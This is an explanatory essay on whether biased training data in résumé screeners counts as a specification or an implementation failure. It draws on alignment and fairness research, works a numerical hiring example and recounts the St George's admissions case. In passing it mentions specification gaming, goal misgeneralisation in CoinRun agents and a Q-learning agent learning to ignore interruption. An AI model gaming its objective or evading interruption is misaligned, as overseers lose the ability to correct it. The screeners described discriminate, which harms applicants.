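# Implementation failures and specification failures in AI systems: biased training data and résumé screening

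## How a system is given a goal, and how two fields sort its failures

A specification failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system is given the wrong goal, so that even achieving it completely would not give its makers or operators what they wanted. An implementation failure occurs when the goal is sound but the system's actions do not achieve it. For example, typing the wrong address into a satnav is a specification failure. If the address is right but the satnav directs the driver to the wrong place because its map is ten years old, that is an implementation failure, and retyping the address will not fix it.

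Engineers tell a machine learning system what to aim at largely by giving it data, so it is easy to confuse the system's goal with the information it uses to reach that goal. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might learn from a company's past hiring, in which recruiters favoured some groups over others. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) treats such a program as a failure of implementation, while *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) classes biased training data as a misspecification. Both papers belong to AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Researchers on algorithmic fairness, who study how automated decisions treat different groups, mostly sort the same faults by the stage of construction at which they arise.

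### From past applicants to a score

Engineers usually build a résumé screener by supervised learning, which means they collect past cases with known answers and fit a model that predicts the answer in new cases. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps for hiring. An employer wants to know how productive each applicant would be, but the applicant has not worked there yet, so it uses data on people it dealt with before. The data can be laid out as a spreadsheet with one row per person. Some columns, called features, hold what the employer knew at the time of application, such as degree, school and previous jobs. Another column, called the label or target variable, holds the outcome that the model has to predict. This might be a sales figure, a manager's rating or, if the rows include rejected applicants, whether the person was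 hired.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that what people call "the algorithm" is really two algorithms, a trainer and a screener. The trainer takes the spreadsheet and produces the screener. The screener takes a new applicant's features and returns a score. The employer then picks a cut-off and interviews the applicants who score above it.

The trainer minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write this as a search for the function *f* that minimises the average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the training examples, where *x* is a person's features, *y* is the label and *J* is the loss. The simplest *J* is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. An engineer can also choose a *J* that penalises some errors more than others, for instance rejecting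 a good applicant more than interviewing a poor one.

People choose the rows of training data, the label and the available features. The data then determine which of those features matter. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, if left-handed and right-handed police officers performed equally well in the past, the training algorithm will not use handedness. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community, so the choice of label affects which applicants rank highly. A department that trains on arrests will rank highly the applicants who resemble its officers who made many arrests.

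The goal therefore enters this pipeline through the label and the loss. An instruction in the project brief, such as "Find us good workers", is not part of the computation. The slides *Fairness in Machine Learning (2016)* describe the task as translating a problem into a question about the value of a target variable, and warn that the proper choice is often not obvious.

Suppose, for example, that past recruiters hired 60 of every 100 qualified men, 30 of every 100 qualified women and nobody unqualified. The engineers use "was hired" as the label and squared error as the loss. Under this loss, the best possible prediction is the true frequency of the label among people with the same features. The features reveal whether applicants are qualified and also their sex, either directly or through a correlated feature. A perfectly trained model will then give qualified men a score of 0.6 and qualified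 women a score of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, every qualified man gets an interview and no qualified woman does. There is no bug, and ten times as many records from the same recruiters would produce the same scores.

The usual test would not reveal the error either. Engineers hold back part of the spreadsheet and check the screener's predictions against rows not used in training, but the labels in those rows come from the same recruiters. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls such records "tainted examples". Because the training data serve as the ground truth, a model that has learned from them looks good by standard evaluation methods. To find the error, someone would have to know what an objective assessment of each applicant would have been.

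### Identifying, conveying and carrying out a goal

Korinek and Balwit draw on economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. In their account, the principal wants certain actions. She has to work out which goals would lead to those actions and convey the goals to the agent, and the agent has to translate them back into actions. If all three steps go perfectly, the agent takes the actions she wanted.

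They give an example of how each step can go wrong. A developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation, because the goal he chose was too narrow. A man tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon", meaning his brother Jonathan, and the call wakes his boss. The man knew what he wanted, but his instruction didn't convey it correctly to the phone. In their hypothetical example for the last step, a developer leaves race out of a résumé screener's data to avoid racial bias, but the screener is still racially biased because its training set is biased and contains features correlated with race.

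They call the screener a failure of direct alignment, meaning that it does not pursue goals consistent with its operator's. Social alignment is a wider standard that requires a system's goals to be consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. The same three steps apply to both, but for social alignment the principal is society, whose members may disagree.

Korinek and Balwit make two remarks that weaken the boundary around the third step, implementation. First, they write that in practice one has to consider the steps together, since they "cannot be cleanly separated from each other". Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, already merges two of them. The system infers a person's objective by watching what the person does, so working out the goal and conveying it become a single operation. Second, they note that some authors do not regard implementation as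 a pure component of alignment. If alignment means only that the system is trying to do what its operator wants, then a system that tries and crashes halfway has perhaps not failed at alignment. An author who accepts this narrow definition and also calls the biased screener an implementation failure therefore places it outside alignment research, while Korinek and Balwit keep it inside.

### Where other alignment researchers put biased data

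The three steps are one of several ways to divide the process that leads from a designer's intention to a result. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, whose vocabulary Kenton and colleagues borrow, distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer intended, the design specification is what the designer put into the system, and the revealed specification is the goal that best describes how the system behaves. A gap between the ideal and design specifications is a specification failure in the sense used above, while a gap between the design and revealed specifications looks roughly like an implementation failure.

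Kenton and colleagues, then at DeepMind, treat biased data as a gap between the ideal and design specifications. They define a specification broadly, so that for a system that learns by trial and reward it includes the environment, the reward function and the training algorithm. The first kind of misspecification they describe is "data misspecification", where learning from the data does not reflect what the human wants. In supervised learning, they write, it can affect both the inputs and the labels. A common cause is that it is impractical for designers to collect and audit a very large dataset, so they use an existing one that does not capture exactly what they want the model to predict. Their example is the web text used to train large language models, which contains many biases and factual errors. Filtering the text helps, but they expect it to remain somewhat misspecified.

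This contradicts Korinek and Balwit, though part of the disagreement is over terminology. Kenton and colleagues define misspecification as a mistake by the designer "in implementing the task specification", so their definition itself uses the rival term. Their category is also very wide. It includes the choice between two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, because an agent trained with Q-learning learns to ignore the possibility of being interrupted, while an agent trained with SARSA does not. It also includes the designer's failure to foresee situations unlike those in training. If data, algorithm and unforeseen situations all count as specification, almost the only implementation failure left is a training process that does poorly on its own loss function. An engineer told only that a system is "misspecified" does not yet know whether to look for a different label or more training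 examples.

Kenton and colleagues report two further ways of dividing the problem. In the "define-optimize" split, someone first specifies an objective that captures what people want, then optimises it. This is close to the distinction between specification and implementation, and a label of "was hired" falls on the "define" side. The other split, which they credit to Paul Christiano, separates intent from competence. The first step is to make an agent that is trying to do what the human wants, and the second is to make it good at succeeding. A résumé screener fits this split badly. It could be trying to find good applicants while relying on poor evidence, or trying to imitate recruiters and succeeding. The screener is a function that turns features into a score, which gives no way to tell which description is right, and Kenton and colleagues think it unclear whether present systems have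 intent at all.

The terms "outer" and "inner" alignment apply to trained models that may come to pursue an objective of their own. Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what people want, and inner alignment is the match between the training objective and the objective the model has learned. The learned objective may diverge from the training objective once the model leaves the conditions of its training, as happened with agents in the video game CoinRun. The problem with the screener in the invented example is what it learned to do in training. It has no inner alignment problem, because it does the same thing in use.

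*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from highly capable AI. It draws a more recent and different distinction, between misalignment and mistakes. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while a system that makes a mistake does not know that harm will follow. "Knowingly" has a very broad sense here. It covers any harm with an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if it could not put the factor into words. Mistakes have extrinsic reasons, which lie in surroundings the system knew nothing about. Examples of mistakes include a joke about death told to a user who happens to be at a funeral, and an agent that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

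Under these definitions, a biased screener is misaligned even if its developers obtained the data in good faith. Shah and colleagues begin their list of misalignment scenarios with a similar case, in which decision-support systems disproportionately reject loan applications from minority groups. They suggest, as a possible intrinsic reason, that part of the model changes the evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. Elsewhere they name training data and the reward function among the inputs that can be incorrect. They also count flawed training data as a specification flaw that can lead to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

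The 2025 paper therefore agrees with the 2021 one, but this is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks, since Zachary Kenton, Tom Everitt and Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote both. The loan example also fits the purpose of the new division a little awkwardly. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they require. They recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, for mistakes, and better oversight of what the model has learned for misalignment. Yet a lender can often detect a skewed loan model by ordinary means, by comparing rejection rates. Shah and colleagues do warn that their areas of risk can overlap and are not exhaustive.

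### How fairness researchers sort the same faults

Fairness researchers have been less interested in whether a fault belongs to the goal than in who made which choice, often because a court might ask. Kleinberg and colleagues treat discrimination law as a problem of attribution, in which the task is to find what caused a gap between groups in a screening process. They trace any discrimination in a screener to three human choices and argue that the screener adds none of its own.

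One of these is the choice of outcome. Bias can enter here by accident, in their view perhaps most importantly when the trainer predicts a human judgement instead of an external measure of performance. Their examples of such judgements are past hiring decisions, managers' assessments and customers' ratings. Another is the choice of features. A firm might record rankings of four-year colleges, which white applicants attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges, which Black applicants attend at higher rates. The last is the training procedure, in which they include the selection of rows. Suppose a manager who feels threatened by very competent women hires women only when their interviews were below average. If interviews help predict later work, a model trained on the people he hired will underrate women, even when its label is a true measure of productivity. An employer sees outcomes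 only for the people it hired, which they call the selective labels problem.

They therefore put "biased data" under two headings. They blame the choice of outcome, on the goal side of the pipeline, when the label is somebody's prejudiced decision, and the training procedure when the label is right but the rows are skewed. This division is finer than the ones Korinek and Balwit or Kenton and colleagues make, and it doesn't line up with either.

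*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) had treated the subject earlier, from the perspective of American anti-discrimination law. It argues that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that data can be at fault in several ways. They can carry the prejudices of earlier decision makers or reflect biases that persist in society at large. The patterns an algorithm finds useful may also be old patterns of exclusion, correctly detected. In that last case the records may contain no error at all, which makes it hard to attribute every biased model to bad data.

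Suresh and Guttag argue that the term "biased data" is too broad to help someone find a remedy. They imagine two colleagues. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces, and the problem shrinks when she collects more pictures of women. The other trains a model on job candidates and the ratings people gave them, and it rarely predicts that a woman will be suitable. He also collects data on many more women, but nothing changes. The smile detector had lacked data on women, whereas the hiring model was trained on human ratings that were a poor proxy for candidates' actual qualifications.

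They distinguish six sources of harm. Historical bias exists even when the data are perfect. In 2018, for example, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives, but whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that figure is a separate question. Representation bias, the smile detector's problem, occurs when the data contain too few examples of some part of the population. Measurement bias occurs when features or labels are poor proxies, as when "arrested" stands for "committed a crime" in places that the police patrol unequally. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones, evaluation bias from an unrepresentative test set, and deployment bias from using the system for something it was not built to do. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition (2022)* summarises a later version of their framework, which adds a seventh source, learning bias, for modelling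 choices that widen the differences in performance.

In their notation, *Y* is the quality one wants to know about, *t* is the process that turns it into the label in the spreadsheet, and *s* is the process that selects which people get into the spreadsheet. Historical and measurement bias are faults in how features and labels are produced, which for labels means *t*. Representation bias is a fault in *s*. Collecting more rows adjusts *s*, but every new row still passes through the same *t*, which is why the second colleague's attempt failed. Enough data would average out random errors in *t*, but not errors that differ between groups.

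Among the authors discussed here, only Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, list design failures and implementation failures side by side. They started with a public repository of more than 800 incidents, narrowed it to 283 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted those by cause. Under design they put the choice of input and target variables and the decision about which errors matter more. As an example, they describe how the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams for others and marked 97% of all UK tests as "suspicious". They interpret this as the result of giving far more weight to catching cheats than to protecting the innocent, though they concede that nobody can be sure how the model was trained.

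Raji and colleagues classify Idaho's formula for setting Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities as an implementation failure, because the team trained it on a highly problematic dataset. According to the legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, the state had to discard two-thirds of its historical records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense. Raji and colleagues also criticize alignment research as a whole. They argue that worrying about misspecified objectives presumes that the industry can make a system carry out any objective it clearly states, but many of the systems in their collection did not work.

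### One column, two jobs

Idaho's records and the recruiters' records are both "bad data", but they have different faults, which partly explains the dispute. Idaho's data recorded the right thing inaccurately, because somebody typed a figure that did not match the facts. The recruiters' column may be an accurate record of who was hired and who was not, and the fault lies in using it as a measure of merit.

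Many real labels allow both descriptions. A manager's biased rating is a faulty measurement of an employee's work and a faithful report of the manager's opinion. Someone who treats it as a measurement will say that the goal (find people who do good work) was sound but the data were faulty, which is more or less how Korinek and Balwit see the screener. Someone who treats it as a report of opinion will say that the engineers asked for the manager's opinion and got it, which is closer to the view of Kenton and colleagues. A satnav takes the address and the map as separate inputs, but a learned screener's label column is both the address and part of the map. It is part of the map because it holds evidence about past people, and it is the address because the trainer steers only by it.

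The disagreement therefore depends on what counts as "the goal given to the system". If the goal is the intention in the developer's head or in the project brief, biased labels are an implementation failure. If it is the label and the loss, they are a specification failure, because a screener that predicted the recruiters' choices perfectly would still not be what the developer wanted. The second reading is easier to apply in practice, since an outsider can inspect a label and a loss, while intentions are easy to restate after the fact. But it also allows almost any flaw in the labels, even Idaho's typing errors, to be treated as a flaw in the goal.

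Two questions help to classify a real case despite this dispute. The first is whether the goal as written was the goal people wanted. "As written" means whatever the system optimises or follows, which for a screener is its label and loss and for other systems may be a reward function or a plain-language instruction. The second is whether the repair changed the target or changed the data and training. The smile detector is an easy case, because people wanted it to recognise smiles, its labels recorded smiles, and more pictures of women fixed it. For the model trained on human ratings, the goal as written was to predict the ratings, which nobody wanted for its own sake, and the model needed a better target rather than more data. The hard case is a repair in which someone corrects the unfair old ratings by hand. The column keeps its name and purpose, so only the data have changed, yet training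 now steers the model towards different people.

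## A hypothetical résumé screener that ignores race

In Korinek and Balwit's example, a developer named Ted leaves race out of the data for his résumé screener, but the system picks up correlates of race from the remaining columns, including name, address and educational institution. They call this a failure of direct alignment because the system produced the bias that Ted, its operator, was trying to avoid. They also call it an implementation failure because he did not correct the biased training data.

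Leaving out race fails because a model can reconstruct it from other columns. In their survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) note that names and spoken languages in a CV may correlate heavily with certain migration backgrounds. Features like these are proxies for group membership, even if nobody intends them to be. If past recruiters favoured one group, any feature that helps to tell the groups apart also helps to predict the recruiters' decisions, so the model will learn to use it during training.

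The effect of deleting the sensitive column varies a lot between datasets. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees with and without that column and measured the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. On American census data, used to predict incomes above $50,000, the gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with the column for sex and 16.65 without it. On a German credit dataset, the gap fell only from 11.09 to 9.32 points. But on Dutch census data, used to predict whether someone had a prestigious occupation, it fell from 34.91 to 17.92. So deletion can help, but an engineer has to measure the result to know whether it did. Kamiran and Calders call the remaining gap the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

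### Two thousand invented applicants

Suppose Ted's company has records of 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, with 500 qualified people in each. Its recruiters hired 80% of the qualified applicants from A, 40% of those from B and nobody unqualified. That makes 400 hires from A and 200 from B. Ted deletes the group column. His data still show whether each applicant was qualified, whether they were hired and whether they live in a neighbourhood called Z. In group A 90% of people live in Z, and in group B 10% do. Within each group, living in Z is unrelated to being qualified or hired.

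Z has 500 qualified applicants, 450 in A and 50 in B. The recruiters hired 360 of those in A and 20 of those in B, so a well-trained model gives a qualified applicant from Z a score of 380/500 = 0.76. Among the 500 qualified applicants who live elsewhere, the recruiters hired 40 in A and 180 in B, which gives a score of 220/500 = 0.44. Unqualified applicants score 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the screener accepts every qualified applicant from Z and nobody else. It therefore accepts 90% of the qualified applicants in A and 10% of those in B.

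The recruiters' own gap was 40 percentage points, and the screener's is 80. Neighbourhood is an imperfect proxy for race, so the gap in average scores is smaller than the recruiters' gap. Qualified people in A score about 0.73 on average and those in B about 0.47, a difference of 26 points. The cut-off widens this to 80 because it turns a score of 0.76 into a yes and 0.44 into a no. At a cut-off of 0.4, every qualified applicant would pass.

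If Ted had kept the group column, the model would have given qualified people a score of 0.80 in group A and 0.40 in group B, and the same cut-off would have excluded everyone in group B. So leaving the column out helped here, though not by much.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that letting an algorithm use race is sometimes the best way to reduce the effect of biased data. This seems to conflict with the result here. In their example, a college uses letters of recommendation to predict applicants' grades, and some teachers write weaker letters for one racial group. Only an algorithm that uses race can detect that students from this group get better grades than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. The bias in that example is in a feature, and the grades can be used to check it, whereas the bias in Ted's data is in the label, so a model that uses race learns the recruiters' preference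 more exactly.

### If the operator does not mind

In another version of Korinek and Balwit's story about the polarising social network, the developer learns of the polarisation and does not change course. They call this a failure of social alignment because the system achieved the goal he gave it but imposed externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. They also count unfair discrimination against job applicants as an externality.

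They do not say so, but their definitions imply that if Ted learns his screener shuts out group B and does not care, the screener no longer conflicts with his goals on that point but still conflicts with society's. Only Ted's attitude has changed, while the model, the data and the scores are the same.

But Ted presumably also wants good workers. His screener rejects 500 of the 1,000 qualified applicants. If he has 300 vacancies, he can fill them all with qualified people from Z, and an operator indifferent to bias loses nothing. If he has 800, the screener leaves him short of qualified workers, so it fails him too, whatever he thinks about race. Korinek and Balwit expect direct failures to call mostly for more robust implementation and social ones for governance, including rules that apply to AI systems directly, such as a requirement to be unbiased. An operator has his own reason to repair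 the model if it loses him good staff, but otherwise a regulator may need to make him do it.

### Correcting the screener

The simplest repair is to remove neighbourhood from the model's inputs too, leaving only whether a person was qualified. Since the recruiters hired 600 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, every qualified applicant scores 0.60. They all pass, and a ranking no longer favours A.

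This works so well because the example contains only one proxy, and that proxy is useless for judging applicants. A real address may be somewhat useful. Fabris and colleagues note that distance from the workplace and a reliable commute can affect job satisfaction, and that past discrimination shaped where people live. Deleting the address removes both kinds of information. When Kamiran and Calders removed the attributes most correlated with the sensitive one, one after another, discrimination typically fell, but so did accuracy.

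Their alternatives keep the features and change the training data. All of them require knowing which group each past applicant belonged to, so Ted would have to restore the deleted column for training, though the finished model need not use it as an input.

**Reweighing** leaves every label alone but makes some rows count for more than others. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is the number of people one would expect if outcome and group were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The company hired 600 of 2,000 applicants, so without any relation between group and hiring each group would have 300 hires and 700 rejections. The weights are:

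- hired from A: 300/400 = 0.75
- hired from B: 300/200 = 1.5
- rejected from A: 700/600 ≈ 1.17
- rejected from B: 700/800 = 0.875

After retraining with these weights, the model gives qualified applicants a score of about 0.70 if they live in Z and about 0.55 if they live elsewhere. All of them now clear the cut-off of 0.5. But those in Z still score higher, so if the company ranks applicants and interviews the top 500, it will interview the same 450 people from A and 50 from B as before.

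The advantage survives because the weights balance hires against rejections in each group as a whole, so within a group, unfair rejections get the same weight as justified ones. Among the rejected applicants, 300 of 800 in B were qualified, compared with 100 of 600 in A. After weighting, both groups have the equivalent of 300 hires, but B still has about 263 rejected qualified applicants, compared with about 117 in A. A qualified person from B therefore still looks less likely to be hired.

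**Relabelling**, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes some rejections in the disfavoured group to hires and the same number of hires in the favoured group to rejections, which keeps the total number of hires constant. The number of swaps needed is the gap in hiring rates times the product of the two group sizes, divided by the total number of people. For Ted's company this is 0.2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 100.

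To decide whose labels to change, they train a ranking model on the same biased records and pick the people closest to the border between hiring and rejection. In their example of ten job applicants, five men and five women, changing one pair of labels equalises hiring by sex. They relabel a rejected woman with a score of 40% as hired and a hired man with a score of 69% as rejected. He is the only hired man in the table whose ethnicity is recorded as non-native.

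Something similar can happen to Ted. If his ranking model uses the group, all the rejected qualified people in B tie, and so do all the people hired from A. Breaking the ties at random gives a hiring rate of 60% among the qualified in both groups, and everyone qualified scores 0.60 regardless of neighbourhood. But if the ranking model uses only qualification and neighbourhood, it will promote the rejected people in B who live in Z before the others, and demote the people hired from A who live elsewhere. Qualified people then score 0.70 in Z and 0.50 elsewhere, so the ranking has made neighbourhood a proxy for group again.

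Relabelling also leaves as many wrong labels as before. The recruiters had rejected 400 qualified people, 100 from A and 300 from B. After the swaps, the column still marks 400 qualified people as rejected, now 200 from each group. This spreads the injustice evenly, which may be worth something, but 100 people from A whom the recruiters judged correctly now have false labels. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) makes the more general point that undoing label bias takes more than rebalancing the totals, because changing the wrong people's labels may take the data even further from the truth.

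**Constrained training** leaves the data unchanged and restricts which models the trainer may choose. One common constraint, equal opportunity, requires the model to accept the same share of each group's positive examples. Here, the positive examples are the people the recruiters hired. Ted's original screener accepts 90% of the people hired from A and 10% of those hired from B, so it violates the constraint. Among the rules based on qualification and neighbourhood that satisfy the constraint, the one that disagrees least with the recruiters accepts every qualified applicant.

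This rule looks worse in the usual test, which compares its decisions with the recruiters'. It disagrees with them on 400 of the 2,000 applicants, while the original screener disagreed on 340, so measured accuracy falls from 83% to 80%. But accuracy at identifying the applicants who were really qualified rises from 75% to 100%. Favier and colleagues therefore call the well-known trade-off between fairness and accuracy a false one, since the accuracy in question is agreement with data that everyone assumes to be biased. They cite experiments by Wick and colleagues, who built a fair synthetic dataset, added label bias and selection bias to it, and trained models on the result. The models trained with a fairness intervention were more accurate on the original, unbiased data.

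*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that a constraint of this kind recovers the best possible classifier under certain conditions. In its model, the labels for group A are correct, but some of B's positive examples are labeled negative, some of B's examples are missing, or both. Without the constraint, the classifier that best fits this data may reject everyone in B. Under equal opportunity, a classifier that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, which causes too many errors if A is large enough. When B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier errs in fewer than a third of cases, the constraint works however severe the bias, as long as some correctly labeled positive examples from B remain. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, again under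 conditions on the bias and on the classifier to be recovered.

Equalised odds also requires the model to wrongly accept the same share of each group's negative examples. In Ted's records, the rule that accepts everyone qualified appears to wrongly accept 100 of the 600 people rejected from A (17%) and 300 of the 800 rejected from B (38%). The recruiters should have hired these people, but the constraint treats the labels as accurate, so it would rule out the correct model. Blum and Stangl find the same weakness in their setting whenever the labels are biased.

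### What a correction has to assume

In the example, Ted has a column that records who was qualified, and he could have used it as the label instead of the recruiters' decisions. A real company has only degrees, job titles and an old record of who got hired, so it has to make an assumption about how many good applicants the recruiters turned down.

Consider a different history behind the same hiring totals. Group A again has 500 qualified applicants, but group B has only 250, perhaps because of worse schools, and the recruiters hired 80% of the qualified people in both. They still hired 400 people from A and 200 from B. Reweighing uses nothing but these totals and the group sizes, so the weights are identical to the ones above. The results for qualified applicants are not:

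| | Biased recruiters (500 qualified in A, 500 in B) | Even-handed recruiters (500 in A, 250 in B) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score, lives in Z | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Uncorrected score, lives elsewhere | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Reweighed score, lives in Z | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Reweighed score, lives elsewhere | 0.55 | 0.85 |

In the second history, the original model had no neighbourhood bias, and reweighing creates one. Relabelling does worse because it still requires 100 promotions from B, where only 50 qualified people were turned down. The other 50 promotions go to people who could not do the job.

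Both methods therefore assume that the groups are qualified at equal rates, and engineers can easily apply them without noticing this assumption. For example, AIF360, a fairness software toolkit, includes a ready-made function for Kamiran and Calders's reweighing. Users specify the privileged and unprivileged groups, and the function computes the same weights whether or not those groups were equally qualified.

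Data can also be biased when both groups have the same proportion of positive labels. Blum and Stangl describe a case like the following, given here in round numbers. Of 400 people in group B, 100 are good candidates, the same proportion as in group A. Two-thirds of the other 300 are missing from the data, which leaves 100, and 50 of the good candidates are wrongly labeled negative. The data now contain 200 people, 50 of them labeled positive, which is still one in four. Reweighing therefore corrects nothing, although half the good candidates have the wrong label.

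Dropping the neighbourhood assumes that where people live has no bearing on the job beyond what the other columns show. It requires no assumption about rates of qualification, and in the second history it does no harm. Equal opportunity does require an assumption about rates unless the model can identify qualified people perfectly, as it can in this example, where the rule that accepts everyone qualified satisfies the constraint in both histories. Suppose the best available rule gets a random tenth of cases wrong. It will accept 90% of the good workers in a group where it accepts half the applicants, but 75% in a group where it accepts a quarter. Equal opportunity would forbid this rule, which is why Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates, meaning equal true rates of positive cases. They concede that this may not be realistic in every setting, though they point to alleged crimes that occur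 at similar rates across groups but have very different arrest rates.

Favier and colleagues make the assumption explicit. They ask engineers to treat the data as a distorted record of an imagined fair world, and to choose a correction that would make the model accurate in that world. They consider two versions of it. Under statistical parity, the good outcome is equally common in every group. Under "We're All Equal", people with the same features have the same chance of the good outcome whatever their group, but the groups may differ in their features. Without the recruiters' bias, Ted's first history satisfies both versions, while the second satisfies only "We're All Equal".

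An engineer can check some of these assumptions against evidence. Favier and colleagues derive properties that the biased data must have under each combination of fair world and type of bias, so an engineer can at least reject assumptions that don't fit the data. Outside evidence would help more. Fabris and colleagues mention correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers applications that are identical except for the applicant's apparent race and find that Black applicants hear back less often. If such a study found that Ted's recruiters made offers to people from A twice as often as to equally qualified people from B, his 400 hires from A and 200 from B would imply that the two groups had equal numbers of qualified applicants, and the first history would be correct.

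Whether "correcting the data" amounts to choosing a goal depends on why the engineer believes the correction is right. If Ted reweighs because he has good evidence that the groups are equally qualified, he is making a factual claim about the past, and his goal is still to find qualified people. If he applies the same weights knowing that the groups' qualification rates differ, he is adopting a new goal, such as equal access to jobs, and may have good reasons for it.

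Kamiran and Calders recommend their methods for both purposes. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau's records favour white men for board positions. They remark that the bureau's historical labels "only partially represent the task we want to learn", which sounds much more like a specification failure than an implementation failure. In another, a bank is tempted to use ethnicity as a proxy for whether a borrower's family could help with the mortgage. The bank's labels may be correct, and correcting for ethnicity would make its predictions less accurate. They also cite the European Court of Justice's 2011 ruling that insurers may not charge women less than men, even though men have more accidents. The court imposed a different goal on insurers, although nobody thought the accident records were wrong.

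Most companies in Ted's position will have neither good evidence of equal rates nor a clear decision to ignore unequal ones, so they will be guessing. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that this is hard to avoid. They grant that accuracy is a debatable standard when the labels come from a biased process, but they keep it because any alternative would require assumptions about which people were mislabelled. Without outside evidence, choosing between the two histories partly means deciding whether it is worse to pass over good people from B or to penalise good people from A, which is a question about goals.

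The goal as written was not the goal that people wanted. The screener's label was "was hired", but Ted wanted qualified people chosen without regard to race. Korinek and Balwit can still call his goal sound because they mean the one he had in mind. Some repairs change the target and others don't. Dropping the neighbourhood changes only the model's inputs, not the target, while relabelling edits the target column directly. Reweighing and constrained training keep every label but change what the trainer minimises or which models it can select. They therefore also change the goal as written, though an engineer would probably describe reweighing as fixing the data.

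## Two programs modelled on past selections: St George's and Amazon

Unlike Ted, who wanted good workers and ended up with a copy of his recruiters, Geoffrey Franglen set out to copy human selectors. He was vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors. In the 1970s he began writing a program to take over the first round of selection, and IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* quotes him as saying that it mimicked the behaviour of the human assessors. He hoped to save time and remove inconsistencies in the way the staff chose.

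Most applicants went out in this first round. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, put the number of applicants at about 2,000 a year, for 150 places. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed. So some 1,500 people a year got no further than the written form. (IEEE Spectrum gives a higher figure of 2,500 applicants.)

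### How closely the program matched the panel

Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, turned what he found into rules, and adjusted the rules until the results matched their choices. He was doing by hand what a training algorithm does, with the panel's gradings as the labels, though this was not machine learning. In 1979 the school put its applicants through both the program and the human assessors. Lowry and Macpherson report a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the two agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. These statistics differ, because a correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, while agreement is the share of verdicts that match. Either way, the result satisfied the school's administrators, and by 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

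The national application form had no question about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average. Without the full scale, it is hard to tell how much 15 points mattered. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of the Race Relations Act 1976, found that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year purely because of their race or sex. About 40 of them would have received offers if they had done as well at interview as everyone else.

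The 1979 test could not have exposed this, because the panel had the same bias. The agreement figure also depended very little on the penalties. Suppose that the program matched the panel on 90% of 2,000 applicants, and that the number of interviews was fixed. Removing the penalties would have given interviews to at most 60 more people and taken them from as many others, changing at most 120 decisions, or 6% of the total. The program would still have agreed with the panel at least 84% of the time. Almost all of the match came from Franglen's other rules, so a high score on this test did not show how much the program discriminated, or whether it did at all.

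Some staff noticed that successful applicants were not a very diverse group. They reviewed the program and found the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen told them that he had derived these rules from earlier admissions data and that their effect would be marginal. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, took the matter to the Commission.

The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, but chose not to serve a formal notice. UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School* records an education minister's statement that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The school also tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

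One of the Commission's main criticisms was that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias. It advised that nobody should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection, and that the national form should include a question on racial origin. IEEE Spectrum writes that the Commission "mandated" this question, but Lowry and Macpherson call it a recommendation. They are probably right, since the minister spoke only of opening discussions about possible monitoring.

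Without the question, nobody could tell how a school treated its applicants, because the share of students with non-European names means little unless one also knows the share of applicants. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, which made St George's look like one of the better London schools. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison "more worrying than reassuring" because of what it implied about the other schools.

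### Copying decisions and predicting merit

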